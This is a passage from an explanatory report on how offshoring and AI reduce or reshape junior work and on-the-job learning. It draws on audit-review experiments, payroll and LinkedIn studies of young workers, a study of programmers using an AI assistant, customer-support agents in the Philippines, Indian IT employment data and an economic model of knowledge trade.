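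Juniors may also learn by reviewing. Carrasco concedes that reviewing other people's work can produce expertise, though she expects it to take longer without the basic practice. If a junior needs four hours to prepare a cash file and half an hour to review one, she can review eight files in the time it takes to prepare one, and she will see more variety. But she seldom finds out what she missed, whereas a preparer who gets something wrong is likely to hear about it from the reviewer. Even the best group in Carrasco's experiment overlooked more than six of the eight errors on average, and in a real audit they would have believed that the file was mostly sound.

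Simulation solves this problem, since whoever planted the errors can tell the trainee which ones she missed. It also takes little time and effort. Carrasco adapted her material from a published teaching exercise, and her students finished both tasks in about 40 minutes. But feedback may help reviewers less than one would hope. In the 2015 conference paper, telling novices how their work had turned out helped those doing confirmations more than those reviewing. An exercise also teaches only what its author thought of, and nobody planned the lesson about the $3 million. A firm could get around this by turning the odd discrepancies its centre finds into exercises.

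The claim that juniors' other work does not make up for the lost tasks is the hardest to judge. Offshore centres free audit teams to spend more time on questions that need judgment, such as a company's estimates, and a junior who watches a partner argue about an estimate may learn more than she would by ticking off invoices. Automated tools have had a similar effect in Canada, according to a summary from the American Accounting Association. Staff auditors get complex work earlier, but they also spend less time with clients and senior colleagues, so they learn less on the job.

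The routine work also did not always train people who stayed at the firm. A manager at a German firm told Aschauer and Quick that interns used to do much of what the centre now does, and that they soon left. He would rather give an unfamiliar task to someone at the centre, who gets introductory training and tends to stay longer. If the people who did this work often left within months, the firm lost less expertise by sending it away than the partners' memories suggest.

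The evidence supports the modest claim that beginners learn to review more slowly if they skip the basic work, but not that they never learn. The obvious test would be to give managers a cash file with planted errors and compare those who once did cash testing with those who joined after it went offshore, but none of these studies did so. Measures of audit quality cannot replace that test. Sherwood found no evidence that greater use of offshore centres lowers quality, while *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality* (2024) found that companies corrected their published accounts more often after audit firms began offshoring. Neither result separates the effect of poor work at the offshore centre from that of poor reviewing at home.

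### Keeping some of the work at home

*Offshore delivery centres* (2024), a list of good practices from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, recommends that firms train new UK graduates on the job in the routine tasks that usually go to offshore centres, so that the graduates can understand and review the centres' work. It also advises firms to expand their centres only as fast as they can provide enough qualified people in the UK to supervise them.

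A firm could do this without bringing all the work back. Suppose a centre does ten kinds of task, each for $300 less than it would cost to have a first-year do it. If every graduate does each kind of task three times, the firm gives up 10 × 3 × $300 = $9,000 of its savings per graduate, less than half of the $20,000 that teaching a first-year cost in the earlier example. It is unclear whether three times is enough, and the graduate would still need a senior to go through her mistakes with her.

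A firm can also send trainees to work in its centre. One firm in Aschauer and Quick's study places interns there for about six months between their bachelor's and master's degrees, where they learn the routine procedures. The firm hopes they will apply for a job when they graduate. Such placements are easier when the centre is in the same country, as many in continental Europe are, than when it is in India.

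Both remedies face the problem Becker identified. Knowing how to test cash is useful at any audit firm, so a rival can avoid spending the $9,000 and hire the graduate once another firm has trained her. The FRC says firms should not treat its list as a mandatory checklist, so any firm is free to do this.

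## What AI is doing to junior hiring and learning

Audit firms that sent work abroad mostly kept hiring beginners but gave them different tasks. Firms that adopt AI may do the same, or they may hire fewer beginners. How many beginners a firm hires and how well they learn are separate questions. A bank that halves its graduate intake can still train the remaining graduates well. Another bank may hire as many graduates as ever but give a model all the work they used to learn from, so its future managers learn little and its hiring figures don't show the problem.

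### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their payroll study in August 2026. They use anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of American employers from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these employers have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The study ranks occupations by how much a language model could help with their tasks and divides them into five groups.

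Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, but they have 89, about 19% fewer. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

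By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 16% in the 2025 version of the study is not comparable because it came from a regression that controlled for other changes at each firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that such regressions still point to a decline but have become more sensitive to how they are set up. The simple comparison avoids that sensitivity, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from a bad few years at companies that employ many young programmers.

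The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers leave those jobs has fallen at least as much as it has in the least exposed jobs. People who never get a job in an occupation are not counted among its unemployed, which may be why *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports fewer young workers in exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment among them.

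Pay has hardly changed, and starting salaries for young workers show no clear relation to AI exposure, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. In economic models of training, beginners whose work becomes less valuable can make up for it by accepting lower pay. So far, firms have instead kept pay about the same and reduced the number of beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where the model mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation, while assistance had no clear effect. The link with automation weakened steadily with age, and workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where AI mostly assists. The difference between automation and assistance is the study's best evidence that AI caused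 the decline, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office jobs would depend on how workers use AI.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, study what firms did with AI, rather than an occupation's exposure to what AI could do. The version they released in May 2026 combines LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers with job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These firms make up under 4% of the sample, but they are large and have 16% of its jobs.

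From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at the adopters as at other firms. It then fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept rising. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. The adopters also removed tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs but not senior ones, although this result is only marginally significant. Fewer juniors left the adopters than before and slightly more were promoted, so the decline again came from reduced hiring.

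The timing is odd, because the fall began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when models could do little of a junior's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because not hiring someone is cheaper than laying them off later, but they cannot test this with their data. If they are right, firms made the early cuts because they expected models to improve, and those that expected too much would have to start hiring again. But the data end in March 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

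### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and education

In early 2026, only 4.5% of software development postings were for entry-level jobs. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, when many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, lists both as possible reasons for weak demand for beginners.

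Interest rates seem to explain little. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and the gap in the payroll data kept widening long after rates peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the firms that later adopted AI had not cut staff more than others after rate rises between 2015 and 2021.

Pandemic hiring explains more of the gap, but not all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the same gap when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. But young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can account for 13 of those points, but not for the other 17, which took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

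Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, after controlling for different factors. The estimates come from firms in the ADP data since 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
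| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

The gap of 8.0 points is not statistically different from zero. Whether to control for education depends on why jobs for graduates are doing badly. If firms are hiring fewer graduates because the pandemic left them less well prepared, 9.1 is the better estimate. But AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach. In that case, an occupation's share of graduates partly measures its exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

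### Offshoring as the rival explanation

Hosseini and Lichtinger mention that some observers blame offshoring for the loss of junior jobs. Offshoring is difficult to rule out because companies send abroad the same tasks that they give to AI. A software company that moved its bug fixing to Bangalore in 2023 would have fewer junior staff in the United States, advertise fewer junior jobs and drop routine tasks from the remaining advertisements. So would a company that gave the work to AI. The AI adopters are also larger, with 546 employees on average against 108 for the other firms, and large firms are more likely to have an office abroad.

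Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers did worse in those more exposed to AI. They conclude that outsourcing and remote work cannot be the whole explanation. This is better evidence about remote work than about offshoring. The exposed jobs they looked at include bank tellers and receptionists, whom a firm could hardly move abroad, but also bookkeeping clerks, a job Blinder scored 84 out of 100 for offshorability in 2007. A stronger test would count the juniors that the same firms hired in other countries, but both studies cover only American jobs.

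Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that advertisements for juniors in AI-exposed occupations fell considerably more than those for seniors after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had opened in 2021 and 2022, did not change when ChatGPT appeared, and vanished once they controlled for how well each job suited remote work. Remote work could hurt beginners by depriving them of colleagues to learn from, and a firm that has learned to manage people it never sees may find it easier to hire in a cheaper country.

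### Studies that find smaller effects or none

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive, but neither earnings nor hours changed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which reports the same research, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even in early-career jobs. The study covers chatbots, which usually assist a worker, so it is a weaker guide to agents that do the whole task.

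The American gap is smaller in some other data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs did about 2 points worse than in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources and found that they differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly match, at 21 and 23 points. Auditors, lawyers and most programmers work in those industries, so the discrepancy matters less for them than for young workers in general.

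*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives reason to doubt that AI caused young workers' recent losses. It uses government employment records to measure how much ground workers aged 22 to 24 have lost in AI-exposed industries, relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. The recent loss is about 16%. In the same industries, the losses were about 15% and 18% during the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after them, when no employer was using generative AI. Young workers therefore seem to lose ground in these industries whenever hiring is weak.

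In both earlier periods, the exposed industries also lost older workers, but recently their employment of older workers has held up. This would happen if a new technology replaced beginners and helped everyone else, but also if firms protected their existing staff and froze hiring for some other reason. Monthly survey data up to September 2026 are less conclusive, showing a fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations of about 12% or only 2%, depending on how Meng and Chen combine the data. Meng and Chen do not think aggregate data can show whether AI caused the fall.

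Other government data are also mixed. A Census Bureau study found that industries exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of the trend may have started earlier. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI have slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

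Some firms are hiring more beginners. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said in February 2026 that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for programming jobs. IBM had rewritten the jobs so that beginners would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers. An announced plan is weaker evidence than payroll data, and tripling may add few jobs if the starting number is small. But Meng and Chen also cite research linking the use of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

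There is fairly strong evidence that American firms are hiring fewer beginners for office jobs exposed to AI. AI could explain most of the decline or rather little of it, and researchers have tested offshoring less than any other rival explanation.

### What programmers learned with an AI assistant

The beginners whom firms still hire may learn less from their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this on 52 programmers, most of them junior. Each had to write two pieces of code using Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made Python code for handling several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

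The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging, which means working out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to understand Trio to fix them. The auditor likewise learned from the $3 million discrepancy.

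The researchers also watched recordings of people working. Those who had the assistant write the code, or kept asking it to fix errors, averaged below 40%. Others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, or had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 65% or more, about the same as people with no AI.

These groups had two to seven members each. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better or more motivated programmers to begin with. The quiz came right after a short task, so the experiment cannot show whether the others would have caught up within a week. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

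The programmers who delegated everything finished fastest, so a manager who counts completed tasks will prefer them to those who stopped to ask why the code worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about pay also applies to praise and promotion. If a firm rewards countable output, beginners will put less effort into learning, which the firm can't count.

### Interviews with programmers in South Korea

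Beginners can only learn from the tasks they are given. In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers in South Korea and eight juniors, all students or recent graduates not yet in the workforce, for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). The seniors mostly said that AI let them do the work they used to hand to beginners. One start-up founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on the company's output. When asked, he could not think of anything a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70).

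He had learned the trade through the same kind of work, in a part-time student job writing code to order, debugging and checking whatever came back. He credited that job with getting him where he was. He also said that nobody had an answer to who would become the next senior. A start-up that trains juniors bears the cost now, while the shortage of seniors would come years later and affect other companies too.

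One senior engineer at a large company disagreed. He too could now do most of what juniors used to do, but he said the juniors' work and what they learned from it had hardly changed. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes protected beginners there, while the start-up chose the cheapest way to do each task. This is only a guess, because the comparison includes just one engineer from a large company.

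All eight juniors talked about university. One had taken two courses with similar content and got the same grade in both, but he learned a great deal in the one where he did the work himself and mainly got better at using ChatGPT in the other. He had tried to do his assignments without ChatGPT, but classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores and he could not risk falling behind. If his experience is common, firms will find it harder to tell from a degree how much a graduate knows, and beginners will arrive with more to learn just as firms have less simple work to teach them with.

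Yu and Moon found their participants through their own contacts and interviewed each of them once, so they cannot say how widespread any of this is. South Korea is also unusual because its large technology companies had already mostly stopped recruiting new graduates in cohorts, and its workers use AI about twice as much as Americans do.

### Customer-support agents who learned from AI

The best evidence that AI can teach comes from work that an American company had already sent abroad. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by online chat. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an AI assistant that read the conversation and suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. The assistant's developers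 had trained it to favour what the best agents tended to write.

Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

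The agents had learned some of what the assistant suggested, since they still handled chats faster during its occasional outages than they had before they ever used it. This improvement was greater for agents who had used the assistant for longer or had followed its suggestions more closely.

This happened with a model from around 2020, far weaker than today's, in a job made up of short and fairly similar conversations. Making novices more productive also doesn't necessarily make their jobs safer. If 30 agents each become 30% more productive, 23 of them can do about as much work as all 30 did before, so the company needs fewer agents unless better service brings in more questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the American occupations where young workers' employment has fallen substantially.

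### Which uses of AI teach

The support agents learned from the AI's suggestions and many of the programmers did not, even though both groups could copy what it gave them. One difference is that an agent may see the same login problem many times in a month, and each time the assistant shows how a good agent would reply. The programmers used Trio for a single short session. Agents also had to carry on the conversation themselves, and they soon found out from the customer whether the advice had worked. The programmers' code usually ran, so they had no reason to look at it again.

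The two studies also measured different things. One measured how fast agents answered chats, which can improve if an agent remembers good replies. The other tested whether programmers understood the code, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. The trial with patent lawyers fits this distinction, since the assistant improved the juniors' drafts but improved judgment only among the experienced lawyers. A good draft shows a junior what to write, but she also has to know why the drafter left something out, which the experienced lawyers may have been able to work out themselves.

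A beginner probably learns more if she attempts the task before she sees the model's answer, and then compares the two. If a model has already written "deposit in transit" in the file, the first-year auditor with the $3 million gap can approve it in a few seconds and learn almost nothing. The firm could instead have the software hide the model's explanation until she has entered her own. She would get it wrong at first, see the model's answer, and look for the deposit on the next bank statement to check which was right.

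Having a junior work out her own answer takes time, so firms may not do it. If each answer takes ten minutes and she handles 12 items a day, that is two hours of her day. Asking for her own answer on only three items would take half an hour. Nobody has tested how many attempts are enough.

Some firms build practice into the job without AI. One senior engineer told Yu and Moon that newcomers on her team begin by finding an error as small as a missing full stop in a live product. They correct it, have a colleague review the change and release it to customers. Later tasks are bigger and come without instructions, and eventually newcomers have to find a problem for themselves. An AI model could add the full stop in seconds, but the team gives the task to beginners so that they learn how a change reaches customers.

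### What nobody has followed for long enough

None of this research can yet show whether people who start their careers with AI become worse experts. In fields such as auditing, where a first-year can become a senior within a few years, those who started in 2023 are only now beginning to review others' work. They also trained with much weaker tools than this year's beginners have. If a model can do most of a first-year's tasks in 2026, the effect on reviewers will appear around the end of the decade, and by then the tools will have changed again.

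Researchers also do not know what became of the people whom firms did not hire. The payroll data miss a graduate who would once have joined a large software company but now goes to a small firm outside the sample. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Some of these graduates may learn as much as they would have elsewhere, or more if a small firm gives them wider responsibility. If they learn from less skilled people, as in Ide's model, employment figures would not show the lost learning.

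The obvious long-run experiment would give AI to half of a firm's new recruits, keep it from the other half, and test both groups unaided after three years. Few firms would agree to this, and few recruits would accept being in the group without AI. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to do even some of their tasks without it.

The customer-support study suggests a cheaper method. It measured what agents could do alone when the AI system occasionally failed. A firm could do this deliberately by having its juniors work without AI one day a month, on tasks of similar difficulty, and keeping the results. After a few years it would know whether they were improving, and at which tasks. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots, and Yu and Moon point out that American regulators urge them to give pilots regular chances to fly by hand.

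## Who gains the skill when the work is handed over

Most studies of AI and junior hiring follow beginners in rich countries. When a firm sends junior work abroad, its own beginners lose the practice, but workers in places like Bangalore or Manila gain it and may become experts. When AI does the work, perhaps nobody gets the practice, in which case fewer people become experts overall.

### Two firms looking for senior staff

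Two hypothetical American audit firms each had 40 first-year auditors testing cash in 2006. One moved the testing to its own centre in Hyderabad. The other automated it, though no firm could actually have done so then. Twenty years later, each needs ten experienced managers who can tell a sound cash file from a bad one.

The first firm can look for candidates in Hyderabad, where their number depends on staff turnover. Suppose that 30% of the testers leave each year and the centre replaces them. That rate was about the Indian average when the German financial firm was buying its software. Over 20 years, about 280 people would hold the 40 jobs, but only about 37 would stay for at least five years. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives a turnover rate of 13.3% for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company. At that rate,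 only about 146 people would hold the jobs, but 59 of them would stay for at least five years. Both calculations assume that everyone is equally likely to leave in any year.

High turnover hurts the client more than it hurts India, because workers who leave take their skill to another Indian employer. But it means that few of the many people who do the work learn more than a little.

The 37 or 59 are not yet managers. When the PCAOB visited the big firms' centres, no firm let a centre employee act as the final reviewer, so even a tester with ten years' experience may never have had to decide whether a file was good enough. If a vendor employs the testers, its contract may forbid the client from hiring them. Bringing them to the United States requires visas, and tougher American visa policies have already pushed Indian IT companies to hire more locally, according to Business Standard's *IT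 companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The firm may find it easiest to leave its experts in Hyderabad and send the senior work there too. It would then have its managers, but its beginners in Ohio would have fewer seniors to learn from.

The second firm has nobody in Hyderabad, but it can still hire managers from the first firm's centre there or from rivals that kept training people. A single firm that automates while others train can therefore get by, at the others' expense. The difference between the two firms becomes serious only if most of the profession automates, because then there is nobody to hire in either country.

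### How far offshore staff moved up

This comparison assumes that people who do offshored junior work go on to harder work. Some of the audit centres did take on more, and one centre's list of tasks grew from about 30 to nearly 140. In software, Texas Instruments opened a design office in Bangalore in 1985, and India now has nearly five million developers.

The research institute ICRIER surveyed 651 people at Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026 for *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026). The survey covered five kinds of business, one of which was engineering services and research. Much of this work is done in "global capability centres", which mostly serve a foreign parent company. The parent can use a centre's experts directly, without hiring them from a vendor or moving them abroad.

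Engineering and research firms have also grown faster than the rest of the industry. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) covers 13 listed Indian IT companies between 2010 and 2025. After 2022, the engineering and research companies kept growing their staff by about 7.7% a year. At the companies whose work language models could do more easily, annual staff growth fell from 8.3% to 3.1%.

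Those numbers show that India does a lot of design and research, but not whether its former bug fixers do that work. Texas Instruments hired engineers for design from the start, and an engineering firm can recruit straight from the best universities. Neither study follows people from one job to the next, so neither shows how many testers became designers.

Much of the work also stayed routine. Mishra and colleagues write that the Indian industry relies on a vast number of developers doing "standardised, codifiable and repeatable tasks", and they list weak growth in research among its problems. Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that Indian IT companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing. The losses were in application maintenance, manual software testing and infrastructure support, and she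 doubted these people had the skills for the new jobs in AI and cybersecurity.

A person who has tested software by hand for 12 years has had far more practice than any first-year, but that practice did not make him a designer. He needed harder tasks and an expert to learn them from, as Ide's model of training also assumes. Sending junior work abroad trains experts only where the vendor provides both, and a vendor paid a fixed price has little reason to do so.

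### Whether a rented model keeps the skill

One reply is that automation preserves the skill in the model. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give the economic reason to take this seriously. Tacit knowledge is normally "embodied in individuals, hard to transfer", and each expert has limited hours, but a model that has acquired such knowledge can work for thousands of clients at once. In the customer-support study, the assistant had learned from the best agents' messages and passed some of their skill to beginners.

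The reply is convincing if the model can do a senior's work, because the automating firm then does not need the ten managers it never trained. If the model can do only a first-year's work, the firm is paying for the skill that was easiest to replace and still lacks the senior skill it is looking for. Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, and someone had to repair every result. This suggests that for most firms, models would still be limited to first-year work in 2026.

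A model also learns less from its users than people often suppose. A firm can keep its corrections in a file that the model reads, but they change the model itself only if the developer later trains on them. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would not train on business customers' data without the customer's consent. Firms have good reason to want that promise, because otherwise one audit firm's corrections could improve its rivals' work. But the promise stops the model from learning the profession through the firms that use it, the way a vendor's programmer learns from one client and takes the lesson to the next.

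A client can pay to train a private version of a model on its own examples. The developer usually still runs that version on its own computers, so the client owns the examples but only rents the trained model. The same 2025 terms gave customers the rights to what the model produced but barred them from using it to build a competing model. After 20 years, the automating firm would own every cash file the AI had prepared but could not freely use those files to train a substitute.

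Developers also withdraw models, and in 2025 Anthropic promised its customers at least 60 days' notice before doing so. A firm that has automated a task is in trouble if the replacement model is worse at something the firm relies on and nobody on its staff can do the task or notice the change. An offshore team can also disband, but another firm can hire its members.

A client can avoid having a model withdrawn by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and keep. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Indian company Sarvam AI, which trained it on computers that the government partly paid for. Sarvam charges $0.80 per million tokens, against about $4.50 for a small closed model from OpenAI. Keeping a model is much easier than making one. Krutrim, another Indian company, tried to develop its own models, chips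 and consumer app at once, and by May 2026 it had stopped designing chips and moved from building models to selling computing services. A downloaded model also doesn't update itself. If tax law changes or somebody invents a new kind of fraud, a person has to supply the missing knowledge or find a newer model.

### What AI is doing to offshore junior jobs

Offshore staff do many of the tasks that AI does best, so they should feel its effects early. The World Bank (2025) found that, since ChatGPT's release, South Asian job listings in the occupations AI was most able to replace had fallen by about 20% relative to other occupations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), an IMF working paper, finds that outsourcing has the highest proportion of jobs at risk of any sector in the Philippines, the other big centre for outsourced services.

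In India, 55% of respondents to the ICRIER survey said their firm had fewer entry-level staff than two years earlier, and 35% said it had more. For mid-level staff, 42% reported more and 25% fewer. At senior level, 82% reported no change. Respondents most often named data entry and clerical work as roles AI was phasing out across the industry, followed by manual testing and entry-level programming.

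Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI has slowed hiring without causing large job losses. This conclusion is convenient for OpenAI, which supported the study and whose staff took part in the discussions that led to it. The survey also weighted a firm with 50 employees the same as one with 50,000, so it cannot show how many jobs were affected.

Staff growth at India's largest IT firms has swung sharply. Ravindran and colleagues cite a report that the top firms added a net 17 people in the nine months from April 2025, largely because TCS laid off nearly 20,000. Between April and September 2026 the five biggest firms added 16,055, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. An industry analyst still expected the full year's increase to be the smallest in a decade, and the rating agency Crisil expects staff growth to stay muted this financial year and next, according to Sangeetha (2026),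 in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*.

These companies are still hiring beginners. About 24,000 new graduates joined TCS in those six months and 8,000 joined Infosys, although Wipro had hired only 1,000 from engineering colleges. Layoffs have most affected people with five to 12 years of experience in routine work. In the United States, by contrast, firms kept their experienced staff and cut back on beginners. A plausible reason is that an Indian graduate is cheap and can learn the new tools, while an experienced manual tester costs more and does work that AI now does. If this continues, Indian beginners will still find jobs, but they will have fewer colleagues a few years ahead of them to ask for help.

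*Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, found that India's outsourcing sector adopted AI quickly and slowed its hiring while exports surged. One explanation, from Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*, is that vendors used to hire more recruits for bigger contracts but can now use AI to do more work with the same staff. Exports were also growing before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused the surge. But a client that offshores its junior work in 2026 may be paying an Indian supervisor to check a model's output. If so, offshoring provides less of the training abroad that is supposed to distinguish it from handing the work to AI, without the client noticing.

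Cost should push call centres furthest in this direction. Ravindran and colleagues used industry price guides to estimate that an Indian call-centre agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including office costs and idle time, and a professionally managed AI voice service 4 to 9 rupees. At the midpoints of these ranges, the agent costs about twice as much. Their figure of four to five times holds only if the most expensive agents are compared with the cheapest services.

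The twofold cost gap between AI and offshore agents could close. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, as data centres become more expensive and AI companies stop selling below cost. At their exchange rate, $3 would buy between 13 and 32 minutes of an Indian agent's time, more than enough to reset a password. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, which goes against the forecast. But renting AI still carries a risk, because a client that has let its offshore team go has less to bargain with if the price rises.

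Poor quality can also lead companies to give work back to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for disputes and complicated cases. The AI continued to handle the routine conversations that a new agent would have started with.

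### Ide and Talamàs's model of trade in knowledge work

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, show that AI could lead firms to offshore either more or less work, depending on how much the AI knows. Their model has two regions, an advanced economy and an emerging one. In both, firms' workers attempt problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to someone who knows more. Before AI, the advanced economy sells problem solving to the emerging one, which specialises in routine work.

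For example, suppose a tax adviser in London supports case workers in Hyderabad. Each case worker handles five cases a day, solves four and asks the adviser about the fifth. If each question takes 12 minutes to answer, questions from 40 case workers fill the adviser's eight-hour day.

In the model, firms can use computing power to create AI agents. Each agent can do, without supervision, whatever a person with a certain level of knowledge can do. All the computing power is in the advanced economy.

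Suppose first that AI agents can solve the same cases as a case worker, which Ide and Talamàs call basic AI. The agents take over many of the cases. The best people in Hyderabad can solve harder cases than the agents can, so they stop handling cases themselves and advise on the ones the agents can't solve. Hyderabad then buys less advice from London and may sell some, and firms offshore less routine work.

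Now suppose an AI agent knows as much as the adviser. The advanced economy then has a great many advisers, and each can support 40 case workers. Demand for case workers rises, Hyderabad supplies them, and firms offshore more. Whether an AI counts as basic also depends on the people around it. Ide and Talamàs noted in the 2023 version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that the same system could be basic in an advanced economy and advanced in a developing one.

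In the model, AI agents as good as the adviser leave the simple cases to people because an agent that handles routine cases gives up what it could earn by solving harder problems on its own. A person in Hyderabad who charges less than that is worth hiring. The assumption that routine work keeps an agent from better-paid work is the most open to doubt. All the agents in the model have the same knowledge, whereas a real firm can use a small, cheap AI model for the cases and an expensive one for the advice. If the voice services' prices are right, AI already costs less than an Indian call-centre worker for simple calls.

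So far, the Indian evidence looks more like the case of basic AI. Entry-level jobs shrank in the ICRIER survey, while mid-level jobs grew and engineering firms expanded faster than the rest. But Ide and Talamàs worked from theory and simulation, and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the time ChatGPT arrived, which could also explain these figures. A country that gains while AI is basic could lose that gain as AI improves.

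The model takes people's knowledge as given and leaves out how they acquired it. Under basic AI, Hyderabad's best case workers can move up because they have already handled thousands of cases. Their successors will not have, and India will then have the same difficulty as the American audit firm that automated its cash testing. With the more capable AI, people in Hyderabad still handle cases, but a program replaces the adviser they would have learned from. They may learn from its answers, as the support agents in the Philippines did, or simply pass them on to the customer.

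A government that wanted to protect its beginners could limit what AI may do without supervision. In the model, a worldwide limit shifts AI's benefits towards less skilled workers but lowers output. If only the emerging economy bans autonomous agents, its less skilled workers gain little and its most knowledgeable people lose. India could do little for its junior staff this way unless the countries with the data centres also imposed limits.

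### When the machine replaces the worker abroad

Factories have also both automated work and sent it offshore. In *Robots, Offshoring and Welfare*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2021) studied 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2015. Industries that imported more robots tended to offshore less, and manufacturing employment fell. The job losses were mainly among people whose work a robot could do but a worker abroad could not, and places more exposed to offshoring lost fewer jobs. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, and in Spain robots led firms to import more. The parallel with services is loose because a robot replaces a worker in a fixed place.

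It still suggests that AI's effect on training at home will depend on what work a firm had already sent away. An American first-year whose firm moved cash testing to Hyderabad in 2010 loses no practice when the centre gives the testing to AI in 2026. The tester in Hyderabad loses that practice, and the firm loses a source of future managers. It can draw on its experienced testers until they retire or leave, and then it will be in the same position as the firm that automated.
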